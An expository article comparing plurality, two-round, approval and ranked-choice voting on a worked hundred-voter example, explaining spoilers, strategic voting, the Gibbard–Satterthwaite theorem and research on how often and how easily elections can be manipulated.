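# How Plurality, Two-Round, Approval and Ranked-Choice Voting Change Who Wins, and Whether They Remove Reasons to Vote Strategically

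## Four voting methods and an electorate on which they disagree

A voting method is a rule for turning ballots into a result. When only two candidates compete for a single office, such as a presidency, the choice of rule hardly matters. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only two-candidate method that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and always responds to added support for a candidate in that candidate's favour. With three or more candidates, often nobody has a majority, and sensible rules can pick different winners from the same voters. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over how to handle such elections in eighteenth-century France, and their debate founded the field now called social choice theory. According to *Voting Methods* (Pacuit 2019), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still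 little agreement about which method is best.

### The methods and where they are in use

Under plurality voting, or first past the post, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. It is the most widely used method. A candidate can win with a small share of the vote. Mantell (2026), in *FairVote news update*, pointed to candidates who won American primaries for safe seats in 2026 with 23% of the vote. Mantell writes for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting and uses such results to argue for it.

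Two-round voting uses the same ballot, but if nobody wins a majority, the top two candidates meet in a second vote. France elects its president this way. *Three cities to vote on ranked choice voting this November* (Oberstaedt, 2026), another FairVote publication, reports that Honolulu holds its city elections over two rounds. The ranked-choice measure on Honolulu's ballot in November 2026 would not have changed those elections before 2032.

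In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Governments rarely use it. Fargo, North Dakota, held approval elections from 2020 until a state law banned them in April 2025. St. Louis, Missouri, voted in 2020 for a hybrid in which approval ballots narrow the field to two candidates, who then compete in a second vote. Several scholarly societies, including the Mathematical Association of America, have adopted approval voting for their own elections.

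In ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, election officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer those ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on each. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority. Voters need not rank everyone. A ballot is "exhausted" and no longer counted once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated, so the final majority is a majority of the ballots still in the count. Research papers usually call the method instant-runoff voting (IRV) or the Hare rule. McCune and Wilson (2026) note in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that it is the only ranked method any American jurisdiction uses for political elections.

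*Where will ranked choice voting be used in the 2026 elections?* (Oberstaedt and Huang, 2026), a FairVote tally from September 2026, lists Alaska, Maine, ten cities and two counties as due to use ranked-choice voting that November. In Alaska, an open primary with one vote per person sends four candidates to the general election, where voters rank them. The Democrat Mary Peltola won the state's Senate seat with 50.1% of first choices, so Alaska ran no further rounds (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). The House race did go to the ranked-choice tally, and the Republican incumbent Nick Begich won it with 51% (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, FairVote). Alaskans also voted 54% to 46% to keep the system, which had survived a repeal vote in 2024 by only 743 votes.

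### One hundred voters, four winners

In the invented electorate below, one hundred voters rank four candidates. Their rankings are chosen so that each of the four methods can elect a different candidate. The methods seldom disagree this much in real elections.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | A | D | C | B |
| 26 | B | D | C | A |
| 22 | C | D | B | A |
| 18 | D | C | B | A |

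A is the first choice of the largest group of voters, and everybody else ranks A last. D is the first choice of the smallest group, but all 100 voters rank D first or second.

Plurality voting looks only at the first column of choices. A has 34 votes, B 26, C 22 and D 18, and A wins.

In two-round voting, A's 34 votes fall short of a majority, so A and B advance to a second round. The supporters of C and D prefer B to A, so B wins with 26 + 22 + 18 = 66 votes to A's 34.

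The ranked-choice count starts from the same first choices and eliminates D, who has the fewest. D's 18 ballots rank C second, which lifts C to 40, ahead of A with 34 and B with 26. No one has a majority, so B is eliminated next. B's 26 ballots rank D second, but D is already out, so they go to C, who beats A by 66 to 34.

B and C fare differently under the two methods because two-round voting eliminates C and D together, while ranked-choice voting eliminates only D at first, and D's ballots then put C ahead of B. With three candidates, eliminating the weakest is the same as keeping the top two. So if the same people vote in both rounds and do not change their minds, the methods can produce different winners only when at least four candidates stand. Pacuit gives an example with only 19 voters.

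The result under approval voting also depends on how many candidates each voter approves. If everyone approves their top two, D wins with 100 approvals, followed by C with 40, A with 34 and B with 26.

D would also beat every other candidate head-to-head: A by 66 to 34, B by 74 to 26, and C by 78 to 22. A candidate who can do this is called the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method is any method that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. There may be none, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Not everyone accepts that the Condorcet winner should always win. Borda wanted to count the size of each head-to-head result as well as who won it. The two standards can select different candidates, but in this electorate both select D.

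Ranked-choice voting nevertheless eliminates D first. Political scientists call this a centre squeeze, the early elimination of a broadly acceptable candidate who has few first-choice votes but would beat every rival head-to-head.

A is D's opposite, a Condorcet loser who loses to each of the others 66 to 34. The plurality order A, B, C, D is the reverse of the head-to-head order. Borda pointed out in 1784 that plurality voting can elect a Condorcet loser. McCune and Wilson explain that ranked-choice voting cannot, ties aside, because a Condorcet loser who reaches the final pair must lose to the other candidate. The same reasoning applies to the second round of a two-round election.

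### Where approving voters stop

The result of the approval count rested on the assumption that everyone approves exactly two candidates. Nothing in the rankings requires it. A voter who ranks A first, D second and C third can approve A alone, A and D, or all three, and none of those ballots misstates an order of preference. The outcome moves with the choice:

| Who approves whom | A | B | C | D | Winner |
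|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: favourite only | 34 | 26 | 22 | 18 | A |
| Everyone: top two | 34 | 26 | 40 | 100 | D |
| Everyone: top three | 34 | 66 | 100 | 100 | C and D tie |
| Supporters of C and D: all but A; supporters of A and B: favourite only | 34 | 66 | 40 | 40 | B |
| Supporters of A and B: top three; of C: C only; of D: top two | 34 | 26 | 100 | 78 | C |

So any of the four candidates can win even if every voter keeps the same ranking and never approves a candidate without also approving everyone they like better. Pacuit cites a proof by the political scientist Steven Brams, a leading advocate of approval voting, that sincere voters can always elect a Condorcet winner under this method if one exists. They can also elect somebody else, perhaps even the Condorcet loser, as the first line of the table shows. Scholars have argued since the 1980s over whether this flexibility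 is a virtue. On one view, it lets voters express which candidates they find acceptable, which a ranking leaves out. Either way, it makes methods harder to compare, because rankings alone do not determine an approval winner. Any study that names one relies on an assumption about how far down their rankings voters approve.

### Vote splitting and spoilers

Sixty-six of the hundred voters prefer each of B, C and D to A, but A wins under plurality because those voters divide among the three, which is called vote splitting. A spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner, and under plurality B, C and D are all spoilers. If D withdraws, D's supporters move to C, who wins with 40. If C withdraws, D wins with 40. If B withdraws, D wins with 44.

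Two-round voting protects against some of this, since A would lose any second round, but C and D still split the vote. If either had not run, the other would have led the first round with 40 votes and beaten A in the second. FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods* describes the same weakness, in which a lower-placed candidate with a similar platform can keep the third-placed candidate out of the top two.

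Under ranked-choice voting, D's withdrawal changes nothing, because the count eliminates D first and transfers D's ballots. Supporters of the method usually have this kind of spoiler in mind, a minor candidate who draws a few votes from a similar front-runner. If A withdraws instead, A's 34 ballots go to D, who then has 52 first-place votes and an immediate majority. A, the runner-up, is therefore a spoiler whose presence hurts A's own supporters, since they get C when they would have preferred D. FairVote is thus wrong to credit ranked-choice voting with independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the choice between two candidates should not depend on whether a third is available. The method meets a weaker condition, independence of clones, which covers only groups of candidates so alike that every voter ranks them next to one another.

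Under approval voting, removing a losing candidate does not change the other candidates' totals if voters keep approving the same people. It is doubtful that they would, because a voter who approved D only to keep A out may stop approving D once A has gone. FairVote, arguing against a rival reform, adds that voters avoid spoilers under approval voting only if they know who the front-runners are, there are just two of them, and they do not mind giving one of them the same mark as their favourite.

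### Sincere and strategic ballots

The comparison so far has kept the voters' rankings fixed while changing the counting method. Researchers can study whether this changes the winner by using stored ballots, surveys or simulated voters. The answer can differ once voters and candidates have adapted to the method, because people who expect A to win may change their behavior.

A sincere ballot reports the voter's true preferences as far as the voting method allows. A sincere voter names their favourite under plurality and ranks the candidates in their true order under ranked-choice voting. Approval voting gives a voter several sincere ballots to choose from, as the table showed. Strategic voting means choosing a ballot for its expected effect on the result, given how others are likely to vote. A method is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by casting an insincere ballot. No practical method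 is strategy-proof with three or more candidates.

Compromising means voting for, or ranking first, a candidate other than one's favourite to stop a worse one. A well-known American example is the 2000 presidential election, in which many people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore. In the 100-voter electorate, D's 18 supporters could vote for C under plurality, and C would then beat A by 40 to 34. C also wins under ranked-choice voting, so the two methods, which disagree on sincere ballots, would then agree. C's 22 supporters could equally well vote for D. But if both groups compromise at once, C gets 18 votes, D gets 22 and A wins, so the tactic works only if voters guess correctly what others will do.

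Compromising can also help voters under ranked-choice voting. If five of A's 34 supporters rank D first, D has 23 first places to C's 22. The count then eliminates C rather than D, and D beats A by 71 to 29. Those five voters get their second choice instead of their third.

Burying means ranking a strong rival insincerely low to hurt that rival's chances. In an example from *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013), 49% of voters favour a right-of-centre candidate, 48% a left-of-centre candidate and 3% a left-wing candidate. Under a common Condorcet method, the left-of-centre candidate wins if everyone votes sincerely. If the 49% move that candidate to last place, below the left-winger whom they like even less, their own favourite wins. Burying does not help under plurality, two-round or ranked-choice voting. A ranked-choice count, for instance, ignores a ballot's lower rankings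 while its first choice is still in the race. Approval ballots have no ranks, but withholding approval from a rival can serve the same purpose, and Green-Armytage classes it as burying.

In the push-over strategy, voters help a weak candidate survive an early round so that their preferred candidate faces an easier opponent. B's supporters have a motive to use it in the two-round election above, because B beats A in the second vote but would lose by 74 to 26 to either C or D. If A's place in the top two were in doubt, a few of B's supporters might vote for A in the first round. This would be risky, because B may need those votes to stay ahead of C. FairVote says there is no evidence that voters have used this strategy in real elections.

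Bullet voting is marking only one candidate on a ballot that allows more. It can be sincere, as when a voter likes one candidate and cares little about the rest. It is strategic when a voter leaves out a second choice for fear of helping that candidate beat the first. In the approval election where everyone approves three candidates, C and D tie on 100. If C's supporters mark only C, D falls to 78 and C wins. If every voter marks only a first choice, the approval ballots become plurality ballots and A wins. Under ranked-choice voting, marking a second choice cannot hurt the first, because the second counts only after the first has been eliminated.

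Candidates adapt as well. Green-Armytage defines strategic nomination as the entry or exit of candidates who will not win but who change who does. He sees American party primaries as an organised form of exit, in which people with similar views settle on one candidate beforehand to avoid splitting their vote. In France, François Bayrou withdrew from the 2017 presidential race and helped Emmanuel Macron, a fellow centrist, into the second round. Ballot counts do not show such effects, because candidates who stayed out are not on the ballot.

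Alaska's 2026 Senate race offered a possible case of strategic entry. Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., a retired teacher, reached the November ballot alongside the Republican senator Dan S. Sullivan. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) cites a New York Times report that operatives aligned with the Democrat, Mary Peltola, had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola denied knowing of or taking part in any such effort, and the teacher denied that his candidacy was illegitimate. If nobody had won a majority of first choices, his ballots could have transferred to the senator wherever voters had ranked the senator next. Under plurality voting, the senator would have lost those votes. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) put the teacher's total at 4,760, too few to matter under either method because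 Peltola's certified lead was 12,521.

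## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves and what it leaves open

Compromising, burying, push-over voting and bullet voting all exploit the details of a counting method. In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson wrote that a method that rewards none of these tactics was unlikely to exist. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved them right in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite did so independently in 1975.

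### The statement

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that take a ranking of the candidates from every voter and return a single winner without using chance, so ties must be broken in a fixed way. Voters may hold and submit any ranking, and each of at least three candidates must win under some combination of ballots. Every such rule is either dictatorial or manipulable. A rule is dictatorial if one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the others submit. A rule is manipulable if, for at least one combination of rankings, a single voter gets a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ballots stay the same.

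Because no one proposes letting a single voter decide public elections, the theorem means in practice that every acceptable ranking rule can be manipulated. This includes ranked-choice voting and plurality, which can be treated as a ranking rule that counts only each voter's first choice.

A voting rule is manipulable if a single voter could gain by voting insincerely under at least one combination of voters' preferences, however rarely that combination occurs. Plurality is manipulable even though no single voter could change its result among the hundred voters of the previous section, where A leads B by eight votes. Suppose instead that C had 34 supporters and D only 6, and that a tie between A and C goes to A. Sincere votes would then elect A, but any one of D's supporters could elect C by voting for C.

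### Why a strategy-proof rule has a dictator

In *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, Reny (2001) gave a short proof that needs no advanced mathematics. Reny starts with a strategy-proof rule and identifies the voter who is its dictator.

The first step is to show that a strategy-proof rule must be monotonic. This means that if X wins, and some voters then change their rankings without moving any candidate from below X to above X, X still wins. Suppose instead that one voter makes such a change and the winner switches from X to Y. If the old ranking had Y above X, a voter who truly held it would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ranking had X above Y, so does the new one, and a voter who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. In both cases a voter can gain by submitting a false ballot, so the rule is not strategy-proof. When many voters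 change their rankings, the same argument applies to them one at a time.

A candidate everyone ranks first must therefore win, because some combination of ballots elects them, and raising that candidate to the top of every ballot cannot make them lose.

Plurality fails this test. When D's 18 supporters in the earlier example move C to the top of their ballots, nobody newly ranks anyone above A, yet A loses to C. The failure of monotonicity and the opportunity to compromise are the same fact. (Debates about ranked-choice voting use the word "monotonicity" for a weaker condition, that raising the winner on some ballots should not make the winner lose.)

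We start with every voter ranking X first and Y last, so X wins. We then go through the voters in a fixed order, moving Y up one place at a time from the bottom of each ballot to the top. X keeps winning at least until Y passes X on some ballot. When that happens, the winner either stays X or becomes Y. A third candidate cannot take over, because the swap does not change that candidate's position relative to any other, so that candidate would already have been winning. By the end, everyone ranks Y first and Y wins, so the winner must have changed from X to Y at some voter, called the pivot. The first row of the table shows the ballots just before that change. The other rows rearrange those ballots, and X wins in every row.

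| Stage | Voters before the pivot | Pivot | Voters after the pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, … | X, Y, … | X, …, Y |
| 2 | Y, …, X | X, Y, … | …, X, Y |
| 3 | …, Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y, … | …, Z, X, Y |
| 4 | …, Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y, … | …, Z, Y, X |

At stage 2, most voters have moved X down their rankings, but every voter still ranks Y the same way against every other candidate. If the pivot now put Y above X, Y would win, just as Y won after the flip at stage 1. Without that swap, the winner must be X or Y. It cannot be Y, because monotonicity would then have made Y the winner before the flip at stage 1 as well, so X wins.

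Stage 3 introduces a third candidate, Z, without changing X's position relative to any other candidate on any ballot, so X still wins. At stage 4 the later voters swap X and Y at the bottom of their ballots, so the winner must be X or Y. Every voter now ranks Z above Y. If Y won, Y would still win after every voter moved Z to the top, but a candidate whom every voter ranks first cannot lose. Y therefore cannot win, and X wins even though everyone except the pivot ranks X last.

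We can change the stage 4 ballots into any set of ballots on which the pivot ranks X first without lowering X against any other candidate, so X wins whenever the pivot ranks X first. By the same argument, for every other candidate there is a voter who can make that candidate win by ranking them first. This must be the same voter for every candidate, and so a dictator, because if two voters had this power over two different candidates, both candidates would have to win when each voter ranked theirs first.

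Stage 4 of the proof needs a third candidate. Majority rule between X and Y also has a voter whose ballot flips the result, the one who completes the majority. But with no Z to rule out Y, that voter's influence does not extend beyond the one close vote.

Reny's steps also prove Arrow's theorem, a related result about rules that produce a full ranking for society instead of a single winner. Gibbard's original proof relied on Arrow's theorem. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a formal proof that a computer can check.

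### Approval ballots and second rounds

Supporters of approval voting sometimes argue that the theorem does not apply to it. They are right about the version just proved, which covers only rules that choose a winner from voters' rankings. Rankings alone do not determine who wins an approval election.

The ranking version, however, follows from a broader theorem that Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) about what he called game forms. A game form is any procedure without chance in which the participants' actions determine an outcome. These actions, or strategies, can be rankings, sets of approved names, scores out of ten or anything else. A strategy is dominant for a voter if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other voters do. Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and gives every voter a dominant strategy for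 every possible set of preferences, it has a dictator.

A simple argument links the two theorems. Suppose a procedure gave every voter a dominant strategy for each ranking they might hold. The voters could then give their rankings to a clerk, who would carry out the matching strategies for them. Nobody could gain by submitting a false ranking, because the clerk would only replace that voter's best strategy with another one. Any candidate who could win before could still win, for instance if everyone ranked that candidate first. The clerk would therefore be using a strategy-proof ranking rule with three possible winners, and any such rule has a dictator.

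Approval voting has no dictator, so voters must sometimes lack a dominant strategy. Take a voter who prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If the other ballots leave Y and Z tied for the lead, with X far behind and a tie-break that favours Z, the voter needs to approve Y. If they instead leave X and Y tied, with Z far behind and a tie-break that favours Y, the voter needs to approve X and not Y. No ballot is best in both cases, and the voter has to choose one without knowing which case applies.

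Both of those ballots are sincere. Gibbard's wider theorem rules out any non-dictatorial procedure under which voters could always ignore what others are likely to do. The theorem is not about lying, because, as Vlek (2009) points out in *Allan Gibbard*, lecture slides on the 1973 paper, a game form does not specify which strategy is honest, so misrepresenting one's preferences has no meaning until somebody adds that information. Approval voting may save some voters from casting an insincere ballot, but they still have to guess what others will do. They can avoid guessing if every voter sorts the candidates into only two grades, because approving the whole upper grade is then always best.

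Two-round elections also need the wider theorem. The narrower theorem covers the previous section's model, in which a single ranking determines a voter's choices in both rounds, but real voters aren't bound by one ranking. A supporter of B who tries the push-over strategy votes for A in the first round and for B against A in the second, and no single ranking would produce both votes. Gibbard's strategies include contingency plans, such as a first-round vote together with a choice for every possible second round. His theorem therefore applies to the whole election, even though the second round alone gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely.

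### Ways out, and what they cost

Dropping one of the theorem's conditions makes a strategy-proof method without a dictator possible. The simplest change is to allow only two candidates, since majority rule is then strategy-proof. But someone still has to choose those two candidates. If voters choose them through a primary or a first round, the two stages together form a procedure with three or more possible winners, and the wider theorem applies again. If party leaders choose them, voters have no reason to vote strategically, but only because they no longer have a say in who the candidates are.

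Another option is to limit which preferences voters can have. Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates can be placed on a line, say from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less as they get further from the voter's favourite in either direction. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, describes a rule that gives voters with such preferences no reason to vote strategically. The rule orders voters by the position of their favourites and elects the favourite of the voter in the middle. It belongs to a family of rules that the economist Hervé Moulin studied in 1980. Voters whose favourite is to the left of the winner can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the winner's right, which moves the winner further from their true favourite. The rule also always elects a Condorcet winner.

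Single-peaked preferences do not by themselves make the familiar methods strategy-proof. Suppose 40 voters favour a left-wing candidate, 25 a centrist and 36 a right-wing candidate. The left-wing and right-wing voters all rank the centrist second, and the centrist's supporters all rank the right-wing candidate second. The median rule elects the centrist. Plurality elects the left-wing candidate, but the centrist's supporters could prevent this by voting for the right-wing candidate. Ranked-choice voting eliminates the centrist and elects the right-wing candidate by 61 to 40. If eight left-wing voters put the centrist first, however, the centrist wins.

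Election organisers also cannot count on preferences being single-peaked. The hundred voters in the previous section, for example, do not fit on a line. A and B would have to be at the two ends, because some voters rank A last and the rest rank B last. A's supporters and B's supporters all rank D second, so D would have to be next to both A and B, which leaves no position for C. Conitzer and Walsh note that rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked would not help, because it would force those voters to misreport their preferences.

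Chance offers another way out. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, described two strategy-proof methods that use it. In the first, random ballot, officials draw one ballot from a hat and elect its first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if it is the one drawn, and then the voter wants their true favourite at the top. In the second, officials collect the rankings, draw two candidates at random and elect whichever of the two the majority prefers. In the hundred-voter electorate the results would be:

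| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 34% | 26% | 22% | 18% |
| Majority vote between a random pair | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

Random ballot is most likely to elect the candidate whom 66 voters rank last. The random pair method does better in this example, but it can elect someone whom every voter ranks below a candidate who wasn't drawn.

Gibbard called these methods unattractive, but he also proved that few others are strategy-proof. He counted a method as strategy-proof only if no false ranking could raise a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit the voter's true ranking. The utilities matter because a ranking does not determine which gambles a voter prefers. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of a voter who values three candidates at 3, 2 and 0, and so prefers the second for certain to an even chance of the first or third. A voter who values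 them at 3, 1 and 0 has the same ranking but prefers the gamble. Gibbard showed that every method strategy-proof in this sense amounts to a lottery over rules under which only one voter's ballot counts and rules under which only two fixed candidates can win. If the method must also never elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other candidate, the only methods left are lotteries that pick one voter to decide the winner. So picking the leading candidates in some sensible way and using chance only to break ties is not enough to make a method strategy-proof.

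A method could also return a set of winners and leave the final choice open. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz extended the theorem to such methods. They considered optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Their result covers methods that treat all voters alike and exclude nobody from winning, when there are three or more candidates. Either some optimist or pessimist can gain from a false ballot, or the winning set contains every voter's first choice. For the hundred voters, that set would contain all four candidates. Conitzer and Walsh report more favourable results under other assumptions about how voters compare sets. But an election for one office needs one winner, and adding any fixed procedure for picking one from the set produces a method of the kind Gibbard and Satterthwaite studied.

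### How often a false ballot would pay

The theorem helps little in choosing between the four methods, since all of them fail the same test. It does not show how often a single voter could change the result, and it does not distinguish between a voter who gets a first choice instead of a last choice and one who gets a third instead of a fourth. Vlek adds that a method is manipulable if it does not rule out manipulation, which does not mean that voters can usually manipulate it.

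How much harm strategic voting does is also debatable. Conitzer and Walsh mention political theorists who think that supporters of democracy need not worry about it. Their own list of drawbacks includes the effort voters waste working out how to vote and the disadvantage to less informed voters, whose ballots achieve less. They add that the results don't show a candidate's true popularity if supporters voted for someone else because they thought the candidate couldn't win.

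Mathematicians have tried to measure how common the opportunities are. The first general result came from Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections can be manipulated often*, for three candidates and methods that treat all candidates alike. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, then dropped the requirement of equal treatment. They assumed that each voter's ranking is drawn at random, with all six rankings equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture. For each voter they asked how likely it is that replacing the true ranking with another random one would produce a winner the voter likes better. The sum of these probabilities over all voters is at least

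C × ε⁶,

where C is a fixed positive number and ε measures how far the method is from being strategy-proof. More exactly, turning the method into a dictatorship, or into a rule with only two possible winners, would mean changing the winner for at least a share ε of all possible combinations of ballots. For methods that treat candidates alike, the bound improves to a different constant times ε².

The bound on the sum does not shrink as the electorate grows, so with n voters, at least one must have a chance of at least a constant times 1/n. Friedgut and colleagues call this "non-negligible", which in this field means only that the chance does not fall exponentially fast. They also give an upper limit for plurality. The share of ballot combinations at which any single voter could gain is at most a constant times 1/√n, so a hundred times as many voters makes the limit ten times lower. The limit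 falls because a single vote matters only when the leaders are almost tied, and random vote totals typically differ by about √n.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of candidates k. They put the probability that some voter could gain from a false ranking at no less than

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × k¹⁶⁶).

For a hundred voters and three candidates, the formula gives less than 10⁻²⁵², whatever the value of ε. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible figure and did not think their technique could produce it. Their result matters because it shows that, although the number of possible ballot combinations grows exponentially with the number of voters, the manipulable share does not become exponentially small unless the voting method is close to one that nobody would want. The formula does not show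 how often a voter in a real election could gain by voting strategically.

All these results assume random rankings, which limits what they show about real elections. Real voters' preferences have a structure, and polls often show one candidate well ahead. Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge that no such theorem could hold for every pattern of preferences, since one could always assume a pattern that produces only combinations of rankings in which no voter gains by voting strategically. *Election Manipulation*, a later review by Mossel and Rácz, lists more realistic patterns among the open problems, along with the question of which reasonable method is the least manipulable. Figures for how often the four methods can be manipulated come from simulations and stored ballots.

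A group of voters acting together has more influence than one voter. Conitzer and Walsh describe a result by Lirong Xia and Conitzer that covers a very large class of voting methods, under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. The probability that the group can change the election's outcome tends to zero if its size grows more slowly than the square root of the electorate, and to one if it grows faster. The square root of a million is a thousand, so a fairly small bloc could be decisive where elections are as close as they are in these models.

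### Whether a voter could work it out

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a manipulable method might still be safe in practice if finding a false ballot that worked took too much computation. They studied a voter who already knows every other ballot and wants to know whether any ranking he or she could submit would elect a particular candidate.

For many methods, a voter can easily find out whether any ballot they could cast would make a given candidate win. Under plurality, the voter only needs to check whether that candidate wins with their vote, and under approval voting, whether the candidate wins if the voter approves no one else. For a wider class of methods that give each candidate a score, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found a simple procedure in which the voter ranks the desired candidate first, then fills each lower place with anyone who can go there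 without overtaking the desired candidate.

That procedure fails under ranked-choice voting, where a small change to one ballot can alter who is eliminated first, and therefore every later round. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that the problem is NP-hard for this method, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general solution, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Under the two-round method, however, a single voter's problem is easy to solve, according to Conitzer and Walsh's summary of the field.

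The protection is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the number of candidates growing without limit. With four candidates, as in an Alaskan general election, there are only 24 complete rankings, and a computer can try them all. Ten candidates allow about 3.6 million rankings, but Conitzer and Walsh cite an algorithm that avoids checking each one. The work it requires grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each extra candidate, which amounts to a factor of roughly 125 for ten candidates.

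NP-hardness also describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no fast algorithm can handle every election, but the elections it fails on may be very unusual. In Walsh's tests, the 1.62 algorithm often found successful false ballots quickly, even with hundreds of candidates. Mossel and Rácz take the average-case theorems to show that computational hardness cannot completely hide manipulation. Friedgut and colleagues are more cautious and point out that perhaps only a few voters have opportunities to manipulate, while most have none that they could find.

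People do not vote by running algorithms, but a complicated count may still discourage them from voting strategically. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) cites experimental evidence that the effort of constructing a strategic ballot under ranked-choice voting can have this effect.

A more basic difficulty is that voters have only polls, past results and guesses, while the computational problem assumes they know everyone else's ballots. A large group would also have to coordinate its votes. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore recommend reading coalitional manipulability as a measure of the regret voters would feel after seeing the result of their sincere ballots. An election is coalitionally manipulable if a group could have elected someone they all preferred to the sincere winner.

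## Theory of strategic voting in plurality and two-round elections

Voters who don't know how others will vote can still work out which ballot is worth most to them on average. In a plurality election, this depends on the few cases in which one vote makes or breaks a tie for first place. The probability that a vote decides between two given candidates is called the pivot probability for that pair.

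### What one vote is worth

The standard account comes from Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*. Each voter gives every candidate i a utility uᵢ, a number for how much the voter would like that candidate to win, and gives every pair of candidates a pivot probability pᵢⱼ. Compared with staying at home, a vote for i is worth

Σ pᵢⱼ × (uᵢ − uⱼ), summed over every rival j.

Suppose a voter in a three-candidate race values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. Polls show B and C in front, so the voter estimates a 0.01 chance that their own ballot will decide between B and C, and a 0.001 chance that it will decide between A and either of them.

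| Vote for | A–B tie | A–C tie | B–C tie | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 × 4 | 0.001 × 10 | 0 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.001 × (−4) | 0 | 0.01 × 6 | 0.056 |
| C | 0 | 0.001 × (−10) | 0.01 × (−6) | −0.070 |

A vote for B is worth four times as much as a vote for A, so the voter votes for B despite preferring A. On an approval ballot, the same voter could mark both. These pivot probabilities are far too high for a public election, but dividing them all by a million would not change the comparison, because only their relative sizes matter. If all three ties were equally likely, the voter would stay with A. Switching to B becomes worthwhile once a B–C tie is more than three times as likely as each of the others. A voter who valued B at only 2 would not switch until it was more than 13 times as likely.

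### Why votes gather on two candidates

Pivot probabilities depend on the votes of other people, who are making the same calculation. Myerson and Weber therefore looked for a voting equilibrium, in which voters choose their best ballots given their beliefs about which races are close, and the resulting totals are consistent with those beliefs. They proved that every election has at least one such equilibrium.

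The beliefs are needed because almost any pattern of plurality votes passes the usual test for an equilibrium, that nobody could gain by changing their own ballot (*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, 2014). For example, if a hundred people all vote for the candidate they all like least, no one of them can change the result alone.

When voters' beliefs are included, the typical result is a two-candidate race. Suppose 1,000 people vote independently, each with a 45% chance of choosing the first candidate, 40% the second and 15% the third. A tie for the lead between the first two is then more than 10⁴⁰ times as likely as one involving the third. The third candidate's supporters therefore do better to switch to whichever of the first two they prefer, unless they are almost indifferent between them. Switching lowers the third candidate's expected share, which strengthens the case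 for switching.

The English lawyer Henry Droop described the process in 1871, writing that electors discover "their votes will be thrown away" unless they choose between the two leading parties. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger made it part of what is now Duverger's law, that plurality voting favours a two-party system. Myatt (2004) points out in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* that Duverger predicted only a tendency, while the mathematical versions of his law predict that the third candidate loses all support.

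The theory does not predict which two candidates survive. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, note that in a three-candidate plurality election any pair can collect all the votes in equilibrium. The hundred-voter electorate from the first section has six possible pairs. D wins all three races that include D, C beats A or B, and B beats A. So B, C or D can win, depending on which two candidates voters expect to be in contention, but A, the Condorcet loser, cannot. D, the Condorcet winner, may get no votes if everyone expects a contest between A and B.

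A candidate like A can still win if the majority fails to settle on one opponent. Weber's essay *Approval Voting* gives an example with three groups of voters:

| Share of voters | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Plurality voting has three equilibria here. In two of them, the first two groups unite behind either X or Y and beat Z by 60 to 40. In the third, everyone votes for their favourite, and Z wins with 40% although the other 60% rank Z last. X and Y are then equally likely to tie with Z, so supporters of each have no reason to think the other is the better choice for stopping Z.

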